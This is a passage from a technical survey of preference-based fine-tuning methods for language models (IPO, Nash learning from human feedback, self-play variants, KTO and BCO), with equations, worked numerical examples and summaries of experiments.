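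where $\Psi$ can be any function that never decreases, and $\tau$ plays the part of DPO's $\beta$.

If $\Psi$ is the log-odds function, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then $\Psi(p(y\succ y'))$ equals $r(y)-r(y')$. Averaging over opponents leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, so this version of the objective has the same optimal policy as two-stage training and DPO. But log-odds are very steep near certainty, so raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds about as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 67%.

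IPO uses the identity function, $\Psi(q)=q$, so it maximises the win rate itself, minus the penalty. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so no vote, however lopsided, can outweigh the penalty entirely. The best policy has the same form as before, with the win rate in place of the reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu)/\tau},\qquad p(y\succ\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big].$$

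The log-ratio gap $h_\pi(y,y')$ is the amount by which $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is higher for $y$ than for $y'$. At the optimum, it equals the win rate of $y$ minus that of $y'$, all divided by $\tau$.

The dataset contains single votes instead of win rates, but Azar and colleagues proved that single votes are enough if both responses in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$. Each response then meets a random sample of opponents, so its average result estimates its win rate. Every comparison enters the calculation twice: once as a win, with a target gap of $1/\tau$, and once in reverse as a loss, with a target of 0. The sum of the squared errors, $(h-1/\tau)^2+h^2$, is smallest halfway between the targets, which gives the loss

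$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h_\pi(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The loss uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO's, but it has no logistic function and penalises gaps that are too large or too small.

### When one response always wins

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and everyone prefers the first. The difference in score is then infinite, so DPO's optimal policy gives the first response a probability of 1, whatever the value of $\beta$.

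Under IPO, the first response has a win rate of 3/4, because half its opponents are copies of itself and Azar and colleagues count each of those contests as half a win. The second has a win rate of 1/4. The gap between their log-probabilities is therefore $1/(2\tau)$. When $\tau$ is 0.1, the gap is 5 and the first response ends with a probability of 99.3%. When $\tau$ is 1, it ends with 62%, so the penalty strength again controls how far the policy moves.

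The labels in a dataset are often unanimous even when people in general disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all prefer it about half the time, and with only one labeller there can be no disagreement. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that some public datasets, including Anthropic's, have just one label for each pair. They show that the exact minimiser of DPO's loss then doesn't depend on the reference policy, whatever the penalty strength. The problem goes away when there are enough labels to record some disagreement on every pair. *Explicit Preference Optimization* proves that the best-fitting reward is finite when every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

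Two-stage training fits the same formula to the same votes, so it should also produce infinite scores. Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids them in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from fitting the votes exactly. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection.

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, extended the argument to whole datasets. They assumed that no response appears in more than one comparison and that the policy can set each response's probability freely. The DPO loss on each comparison then keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so the gap is infinite at every global minimum. A larger $\beta$ can slow the gap's growth during training, but the gap is still infinite at the minimum. There, every rejected response has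 zero probability, while the preferred responses need only have nonzero probability. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while giving almost all its probability to text that is not in the dataset.

Their experiments are consistent with this, although they did not measure the growth of the gap directly. In their DPO runs, both preferred and rejected responses became less probable and the policy moved away from the reference. An extra penalty reduced both effects. Unbounded rewards would produce that pattern, but DPO's loss can also lower both probabilities when the gap between them is modest. Training also stops long before the gap becomes infinite, so the proof describes the direction in which training pushes the policy more than the final policy.

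IPO's finite target did not make it robust in every respect. Fisch and colleagues trained policies on 30,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, varying the share in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80%. They scored the resulting policies with the reward model that had supplied the labels. When the longer summary won half the time or less, policies trained to match a separate reward model's scores beat both DPO and IPO.

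IPO can also fail to keep a policy close to the reference. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that the loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. Halving both probabilities leaves that ratio unchanged, so a policy can meet every target and still drift far from the reference. Azar and colleagues' analysis has the same limit. Their proof of a unique optimum requires the data to cover every response that the reference policy can produce, and no language dataset comes close to this. If the data cover only two of three possible responses, infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

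Fisch and colleagues found a stranger effect when comparisons overlap. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, and $\tau$ is 0.1. IPO sets each gap to 5, so A leads C by 10. Adding a third comparison in which A beats C reduces that lead to 6.7, although it would be expected to increase it, because the loss now pulls the gap between A and C towards 5 as well. The smaller lead is the correct one under IPO's objective. Against opponents drawn equally from the three responses, A wins 83% of the time and C wins 17%, and that difference divided by $\tau$ is 6.7. IPO overshot with two comparisons because A was never compared with C, so the pairs were not independent draws from a single set of opponents.

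### The scalar reward that IPO keeps

IPO's loss does not require the Bradley-Terry model, which is why Winata and colleagues call it "preference model free", but IPO still has a scalar reward. Azar and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning could optimise their objective by using the win rate, $p(y\succ\mu)$, as the reward. Hu and colleagues present IPO this way, as the objective of two-stage training with the reward changed to the win rate against the reference policy. IPO's implicit reward, $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, equals that win rate at the optimum, up to a constant.

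However, a Bradley-Terry reward relies on a hypothesis about what lies behind people's choices, which can be false, whereas a win rate is an average of the choices themselves and exists whatever pattern they follow. The weakness of a win rate is that it depends on the opponents as well as the response. Two responses can have the same win rate after beating entirely different opponents, and changing the opponents can reverse the order of two responses.

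### A preference cycle worked through

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The three responses are in identical positions, so there is no reason to favour any of them. Now suppose that the policy that wrote the dataset produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. C's win rate against these opponents is

$$0.6\times0.7+0.2\times0.3+0.2\times0.5=0.58,$$

where the last term counts a meeting with another copy of C as half a win. The table gives the results for all three responses. The Bradley-Terry scores come from comparisons between pairs drawn from the same distribution, with A's score set to zero. For IPO, that distribution also serves as the reference policy, and $\tau$ is 0.1.

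| Response | Share of opponents | Win rate | Bradley-Terry score | Probability under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.42 | −0.33 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

IPO nearly doubles C's probability and cuts B's by more than half. C does well only because it beats A and A is common among the opponents. If B made up 60% of the opponents, A would have the highest win rate, and if C made up 60%, B would have the highest.

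The Bradley-Terry model does no better. If each pair appears equally often in the data, every response wins half its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, although the real split is always 70–30. With the unequal sampling in the table, A–B and A–C comparisons are each three times as common as B–C comparisons. The best fit then ranks C above A and A above B. It predicts that C beats B 66% of the time, when in fact B beats C 70% of the time. If the data contained no B–C comparisons, the prediction would rise to 84%.

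These scores would also apply to DPO. Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and two-stage training have the same optimal policy even when people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the best-fitting scores are finite. When preferences form a cycle, IPO and DPO therefore both favour whichever response beats the most common opponent.

IPO and DPO can still disagree when preferences are less symmetrical. Azar and colleagues tested both on four responses, three of which formed a cycle while the fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. Within the cycle, the first response beat the second 99% of the time. With a weak penalty, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first, which the team attributed to that one lopsided result. This explanation seems incomplete, because a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by total wins when every pair appears equally often,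 and the fourth response has the most wins. Something about the sampling or the training must also have led DPO to favour the first.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One way to remove the dependence on a fixed opponent is to look for a policy that no opponent can beat. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define the goal as

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

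where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ wins against a response from $\pi'$. This is a game between two players, each of whom chooses a policy and gains exactly what the other loses. When both play $\pi^{*}$, neither can do better by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an alternative name for the solution, the von Neumann winner, and credits Wang and colleagues with first considering this kind of learning, earlier in 2023. That such a policy exists follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

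In the cycle, the equilibrium is to produce A, B and C each a third of the time. Every response then wins exactly half its contests against the mixture, so no opponent has an advantage. Any other mixture loses to some response more than half the time. For example, the original policy, which produces A 60% of the time, loses to C 58% of the time.

To estimate $P$, Munos and colleagues train a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and gives the probability that a person would prefer the first. Nash learning is not a direct method, because it keeps both stages of two-stage training and changes only what the first stage learns. Unlike a reward model, a pairwise model can represent a cycle. It also depends less on which responses the training data contains. With unlimited data, it learns the true probability for each pair, however common that pair is, whereas the Bradley-Terry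 scores in the cycle changed with how often each pair was sampled. With limited data, the pairwise model is less reliable for rare pairs.

Munos and colleagues also apply the usual KL penalty to each player for moving away from the reference policy, and prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players favour better options without always choosing the best. The penalty makes the result depend partly on the reference policy again. With $\tau$ at 0.1 and the unequal reference policy from the table, the equilibrium probabilities are about 0.45, 0.18 and 0.37. They approach one third each as $\tau$ falls to zero.

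Finding an equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed reward. Suppose the policy always produces A. The best reply is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A again. Many standard algorithms for such games circle in this way, and only the average of all their past policies settles down. Storing every past version of a large language model is impractical, so Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose latest policy converges by itself. At each step, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, and the policy improves on that blend:

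$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The constant pull towards the reference policy damps the circling. If the policy can set each response's probability freely and $\eta$ shrinks on a suitable schedule, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$.

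For language models, they replaced the exact update with reinforcement learning. The policy generates one response, the blend generates another, and the reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the first response wins. They compared several blends on a summarisation task, using PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The policy trained against a blend close to itself, with a weight of 0.125 on the reference, beat a two-stage baseline 60% of the time. Pure self-play, in which the opponent is the current policy, beat the baseline 49% of the time. A policy trained only against the fixed supervised model, which is essentially IPO's objective, beat it 15% of the time. Even against that supervised model, this policy won 94% of the time, while self-play won 98%. They didn't tune each method separately, and they warn that the baseline used a reward model while the others used a preference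 model, and the two may have differed in quality. The results show that the method works on a real task, but they are weak evidence that it is better than two-stage training.

Even without cycles, the policy that wins more often can have the lower average score. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. One policy always gives responses that score 0, while another gives responses that score 3 60% of the time and terrible ones that score −10 the rest of the time. The second policy has the lower average score, −2.2, but wins 57% of comparisons with the first. Munos and colleagues take such disagreements as a reason to maximise the chance of winning. Someone worried about the terrible responses could draw the opposite conclusion, because a narrow loss and a disaster count almost the same in a win rate.

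### Self-play methods since Nash learning

IPO and Nash learning turned out to be closely related. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, kept IPO's loss but replaced the fixed dataset with pairs that the current policy writes during training. A policy minimises this online loss only if

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\pi)/\tau}.$$

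In online IPO, $\pi$ itself replaces the fixed opponent $\mu$, so the solution is the equilibrium of the penalised game. The average update is provably the same as in self-play, but online IPO can learn from both responses in each pair, which may make its updates less noisy. A second variant, IPO-MD, takes its pairs from a blend of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does.

Some direct methods don't find this equilibrium even when they generate fresh pairs. Calandriello and colleagues found that online DPO and online IPO have different solutions when there are only two possible responses, unless people are evenly split between them. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the solution of two-stage training remains a stopping point for online DPO.

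Online training requires a judge for the new pairs. Calandriello and colleagues use a trained preference model, so online IPO gives up one of the original method's main attractions. Three other methods from 2024 handle the problem in different ways. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), by Swamy and colleagues, samples several responses from the current policy, compares them with one another and rewards each with its share of wins. A learned preference model can judge those comparisons. SPPO, by Wu and colleagues, has a similar full name. It uses a small pairwise ranking model, PairRM, to estimate each response's win rate against the current policy, then adjusts the log-probabilities to match by least squares. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues, uses GPT-4 as the judge, and its practical version trains on the resulting pairs with a logistic loss like DPO's. SPPO and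 DNO therefore avoid training their own preference model by relying on a model somebody else trained.

More recent work focuses on the mathematics of the game and on new kinds of model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) counteracts the circling by taking a trial step, checking which direction looks best from there, and then taking the real step in that direction. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* extends the game to risk-sensitive players. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the penalised game to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. All three start from general preference probabilities instead of Bradley-Terry scores.

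### How often judgements are intransitive

The case for these methods is stronger if cycles are common, but ordinary preference data can hardly show whether they are. A dataset with two responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle. A single labeller's ranking of several responses, such as those that InstructGPT's contractors produced, cannot contain one either, because the labeller has to put the responses in order. To find a cycle among three responses, researchers must ask about each of the three pairs separately.

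Noise alone can produce cycles, in which a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone who answers these three questions at random will give cyclic answers a quarter of the time. Noisy answers can be cyclic even when the person's tastes are consistent. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts cyclic answers 13% of the time. A raw count of cycles therefore overstates how often the model is wrong.

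*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* cites an experiment that Kenneth May published in 1954. May asked 62 students to choose between pairs drawn from three hypothetical marriage partners, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students, or 27%, gave cyclic answers. Random answers would have produced about as many cycles, but all 17 ran in the same direction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The majority vote was also cyclic: the first partner beat the second 39–23, the second beat the third 57–5, and the third beat the first 33–29. The experiment shows that some cycles are systematic, but 27% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary pairs of chatbot responses, because May had chosen options that traded one quality off against another.

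Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals' preferences are intransitive, citing 1969 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Their argument doesn't depend on the answer, since pooling the preferences of people who are each consistent can also create a cycle.

AI judges can also be inconsistent. In *ContraSolver*, Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024) had older language models, including Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, judge pairs of their own responses. They drew an arrow from each preferred response to the one it beat, and found that the graphs often contained cycles. They treated the least confident judgement in a cycle as the mistake and trained the model with DPO on the more confident ones.

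Llama-2-7b-chat's rate of safe responses to one set of harmful requests rose from 66% to 90%. Training on its most confident judgements, without looking for cycles, raised the rate to 86%, and training on randomly chosen judgements raised it to 72%. For Vicuna-7B, all three approaches gave between 21% and 22% on the same requests. Most of Llama's improvement came from discarding doubtful judgements, which suggests that many of the cycles were noise rather than stable preferences that a pairwise model should preserve.

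## Learning from single good or bad labels with a model of human value

The language-model methods described so far learn from two responses to the same prompt, but chatbot users rarely supply such pairs. More often they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under the one answer they received. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss for such labels, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The loss uses a curve for how much people value an outcome, adapted from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, instead of a formula for how people choose between two options. KTO beat DPO in its first experiments, but the curve's tolerance of doubtful labels explains that result better than its similarity to human psychology does.

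### Prospect theory's value function

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992, to explain why people turn down gambles that would make them money on average. They asked people what sum they would accept in place of a gamble, and fitted the answers with a value function:

$$v=d^{\,\alpha}\;\text{ for a gain }(d\ge 0),\qquad v=-\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha}\;\text{ for a loss }(d<0),\qquad\text{with } d=z-z_0.$$

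Here $z$ is the outcome in money and $z_0$ is the reference point, the level from which a person counts gains and losses. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from $z_0$. At the median $\alpha$ of 0.88, doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84. People are also loss-averse. At the median $\lambda$ of 2.25, a loss weighs more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. With these medians, winning $200 has a value of 106 and losing $100 has a value of −129, so the model predicts that people will refuse a coin toss between the two, even though the bet gains $50 on average.

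The full theory also includes a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, for instance by overestimating the chance of rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues left it out because people never see the probabilities that a language model gives to its possible responses.

### The loss, term by term

In KTO the outcome is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta$, the same quantity as in DPO. The loss is the average over all labelled responses of

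$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\beta z_0\big)\big] & \text{if the label is good},\\ \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta z_0-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is bad}.\end{cases}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ replaces the measured curve, whose exponent made training numerically unstable. Like that curve, it flattens on both sides of the reference point, and a larger $\beta$ makes it flatten sooner. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, for desirable and undesirable responses, replace $\lambda$. With $\beta$ and both weights at 1, a good response whose implicit reward exceeds the reference point by 1 adds 0.27 to the loss, and a bad response with the same implicit reward adds 0.73.

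The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy to the current one, which is the average log-ratio over the current policy's own responses. This in effect assumes that a person judges each response against everything the model might have said. It also discourages the policy from making a good response more likely by crudely favouring a whole style of text, because the KL divergence would rise too and the response would gain little relative to $z_0$.

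Computing that average exactly would require the policy to generate text at every step, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the stored data. Within each small batch, they shift the responses by one, pairing the first prompt with the second response, the second prompt with the third response, and so on. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 0.8, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, then $z_0$ is 0.3 for the whole batch. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant.

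The correctly matched responses would be a poor sample, because people picked them out as especially good or bad and their log-ratios tend to be extreme. But a mismatched response usually has nothing to do with its prompt, so the estimate is biased. The team defend the estimate by analogy with another of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, that people judge by whatever comes easily to mind, such as outputs they have recently rated. They offer no evidence that labellers use such a baseline. When the policy has already had supervised training on the same good responses, the estimate soon approaches zero and developers can leave it out.

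### Human-aware losses, and DPO as one of them

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a wider class, which they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs to the class if, apart from a constant, it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[a_{x,y}\;v\big(r_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[\,r_\theta(x,y')\,]\big)\Big],$$

where $r_\theta$ is a scaled log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, $v$ is any function that never decreases, $a_{x,y}$ is a nonzero coefficient and $Q$ is the distribution that supplies the reference point.

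DPO fits this form. Its reference point is the implicit reward of the rejected response, and its value function is $\log\sigma$. Read this way, DPO includes a utility function for people, although its derivation involves only their choices. The function has a kind of loss aversion. If the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 below the rejected response's, the value falls by 1.43 from its level at a gap of zero, whereas if it is 2 above, the value rises by only 0.57, a ratio of 2.5. This ratio is fixed in prospect theory, but in DPO it grows with the gap, from 1.6 at a gap of 1 to 4.9 at a gap of 4. DPO also becomes more sensitive to losses as they grow, whereas the human curve flattens.

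A loss can count as human-aware without capturing much about human psychology. The definition requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity, so a linear value function qualifies. To test whether being human-aware matters, the team compared two such losses, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with SLiC and a method that marks each training response as good or bad and then prompts the model for good ones. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every scale, though the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. However, neither SLiC nor the good-or-bad method compares the policy with a reference policy in its loss. Tang and colleagues' version of SLiC does, by applying a hinge to the difference in log-ratios, and it would count as human-aware. The experiment may therefore have measured the benefit of a reference policy.

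One result from that comparison helped motivate KTO. The offline PPO received a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B. A simple good-or-bad signal seemed to contain most of the useful information.

### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models of about 1 to 30 billion parameters on three public preference datasets. They split each pair into one good and one bad example, then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with the answers used for supervised training. After supervised training, KTO and DPO performed about equally well. Without it, KTO was significantly better on Llama-7B and Llama-30B, and the DPO models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

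The gap was largest when the team trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
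| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, with DPO's $\log\sigma$ curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, bad labels weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good labels weighted double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

KTO's gains do not depend on seeing both responses in a pair. In the run with one response per prompt, it used half the data and still beat DPO by 10 points on GSM8K. In a similar test on Mistral-7B, KTO with one response per prompt won 63% of comparisons and DPO won 60%, although KTO had 72% less data. KTO also did better than DPO on Llama-7B after the team discarded 90% of the good examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate.

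Most of KTO's advantage in this experiment comes from the shape of the logistic function. Replacing it with DPO's curve lowers the two benchmark scores by 11.0 and 9.4 points, bringing them close to DPO's own, whereas fixing the reference point at zero lowers each score by about 4 points.

KTO did not win on every benchmark. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, it scored 31.2 against DPO's 36.5. These benchmarks also measure correct answers rather than human approval, but paid annotators did compare Mistral-7B's answers with human-written ones. They preferred the model's answers 73% of the time when it was trained with KTO and 62% when it was trained with DPO, over 214 comparisons each. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 65% and 60%.

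### Binary classifiers and later comparisons

In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) derived a similar method, BCO, without drawing on psychology. BCO trains the policy as a classifier that predicts whether a response earned a thumbs-up, with the implicit reward as its score. The usual loss for such a classifier is $-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta)$ for a good response and $-\log\sigma(-\hat r_\theta)$ for a bad one. Jung and colleagues proved that the sum of the two is always larger than the DPO loss on the same pair, so reducing the sum lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

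The classifier's loss can be far above the DPO loss it bounds. If the good response has an implicit reward of 1 and the bad one −1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classifier's is 0.63. Adding 3 to both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged but raises the classifier's to 2.15. BCO therefore subtracts a shift $\delta$ from each reward, set halfway between the average implicit reward of the good examples and that of the bad ones. The probability of a thumbs-up becomes $\sigma(\hat r_\theta-\delta)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a fixed threshold in place of the second response, so BCO still assumes a logistic model of judgement even though it doesn't need pairs.

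Single labels also mix the quality of a response with the difficulty of its prompt. If a model writes well but codes badly, its thumbs-up examples will be mostly about writing and its thumbs-down examples mostly about code. BCO corrects for this by giving more weight to thumbs-down examples whose prompts resemble those in the thumbs-up set. Jung and colleagues simulated such feedback by counting UltraFeedback responses with a top helpfulness score as thumbs-up and the rest as thumbs-down. With StableLM-2-1.6B, KTO failed to improve on the supervised model for two of three datasets, while BCO improved on it for all three.

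Jung and colleagues also found that KTO raised the win rate only about half as much as DPO did on Anthropic's paired dialogue data, which conflicts with the original experiments. One possible reason is that they used a single learning rate for all methods, a fifth of the starting value that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. But the original comparisons mostly used DPO's learning rate too, so the base models or the data may matter more.

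Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, used DPO, KTO and BCO to train five base models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, then measured how often adversarial prompts drew out a harmful answer. KTO's rate was lower than DPO's on four of the five models, and BCO's was the lowest of the three on all five. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 88% for DPO, 40% for KTO and 3% for BCO. For general helpfulness, KTO beat DPO on four models and BCO on three. The ranking depends on the data as well as the model. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B to prefer better answers to harmless questions over worse ones, instead of answers over refusals, the attack rate was 32% for KTO, 10% for BCO and 9% for DPO.

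### Human psychology or tolerance of bad labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves offer an explanation of KTO's success that doesn't rely on psychology. Human feedback contains many errors, and KTO largely ignores the examples that look most like errors. The table shows how strongly a good example affects the policy as its implicit reward moves above or below the reference point. For DPO, the reference point is the rejected response's implicit reward. The last column gives the slope of Kahneman and Tversky's median curve. It uses different units, so only its pattern from row to row can be compared with the other columns.

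| Position relative to reference point | DPO | KTO | Measured human curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.74 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| +5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

DPO's gradient is largest on the examples that the policy gets most wrong, while KTO's is close to zero. The small gradient helps if those examples are mislabelled. If they are correct but difficult, the policy underfits, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more training. They expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent preferences, but show that contradictory labels can leave a DPO-trained policy favouring the minority's answer. KTO's protection from bad labels comes from the logistic function that replaced the human value curve, which barely flattens over this range.

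The replacement helps when some labels are wrong. With both weights set to 1 and a fixed reference point, a response's losses under the right and wrong labels add up to 1. If labellers give the wrong label a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, the expected loss is $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is the loss under the right label. When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, errors shrink the differences in expected loss between policies but don't change which policy is best.

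Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle to pairs in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They replaced DPO's $-\log\sigma$ with a logistic curve that levels off in both directions, then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on data with some labels deliberately reversed. On UltraFeedback, their loss led DPO by 3.0 points with no reversed labels (63.3% against 60.3%) and by 5.2 points with 40% reversed (60.7% against 55.5%). On Anthropic's data, the lead grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points. They did not test KTO, and their proof assumes that errors are equally likely on easy and hard examples, which they admit is unrealistic. Still, a loss with a curve like KTO's outperformed DPO without being based on a theory of human value.

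The drawback is that KTO discards information about how good a response is. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the labels on a response are good. KTO's expected loss on that response falls as the response becomes more probable if $p\lambda_D$ is greater than $(1-p)\lambda_U$, and rises otherwise. With equal weights, training raises the probability of any response that more than half of labellers like, and the target is the same whether 51% or 95% of them like it. Haldar and colleagues prove that, for the whole distribution, KTO's optimum depends only on whether a response is more probable among the good examples than among the bad ones. BCO's optimum also reflects how much more probable it is.

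In KTO, loss aversion sets the share of labellers who must approve of a response before training favours it. If $\lambda_U$ is 2.25 times $\lambda_D$, as the median person's answers would suggest, that share is 69%. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead choose the weights mainly to correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, and advise giving good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. In their test, doubling the weight on bad labels, which is close to human loss aversion, cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5. They say extra weight on bad examples may still suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

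KTO is still explained by people's aversion to losses, even when good and bad labels are weighted equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO by saying that a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up, then gives default weights of 1.0 for both. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of what models learn from preference pairs, also sets both to 1.0. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), the labels come from running programs, so the weights can't describe any person's aversion to losses.

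Tolerance of bad labels can't be the whole explanation either. In the main experiment by Haldar and colleagues, the label followed from how the team built each example, so a fixed refusal was good for a harmful request and bad for a harmless one. Such data contain few errors, yet KTO still beat DPO on most of the models. Ethayarajh and colleagues also point out that comparisons do not determine how much people value each response. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes those values but leaves the comparisons the same. That could favour KTO when people label responses one at a time. It is a less convincing explanation for the experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, where the labels came from splitting pairs and so did not show whether both responses were good or both were bad.

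*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with KTO, restored the weighting function, on the assumption that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way as the odds of a gamble. It therefore made two changes to DPO, KTO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. It limited how much each token's probability ratio could count, and it repeatedly reset the reference policy to a recent version of the policy being trained. With these changes, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on a fixed dataset matched models trained on freshly generated responses. Without them, training on fresh responses had given win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on the fixed dataset.

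Most of that improvement came from resetting the reference policy, which has an obvious engineering rationale. The changes also helped in GRPO training on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where no human judgement was involved. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because mathematical reasoning is still written in human language, but they accept that a theory developed for money may not extend to text. Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier called the value function for gambles "almost certainly different" from the way people judge writing, and left finding the right function to future work.

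## Judging sequences of actions by reward or by regret

DPO and related methods treat a response as a single action, which a person judges as a whole. A robot arm takes hundreds of small actions, and people usually judge it by comparing short segments of its behaviour, which may start and stop anywhere. Since Christiano and colleagues' work in 2017, most researchers have assumed that people compare the total reward in each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed instead that people judge how close each segment comes to the best possible behaviour. Under that assumption, the policy's probabilities are enough to score a segment, which gave researchers a new way to train without a reward model.

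### Partial return and regret

The partial return of a segment $\xi$ is the sum of its rewards, $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$. The partial-return model is the Bradley-Terry model with this sum as the score.

Regret needs two more quantities. $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from state $s$ onwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then behaves in the best possible way. The difference, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, is the optimal advantage of the action, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret adds up these shortfalls, and people tend to choose the segment with less of it:

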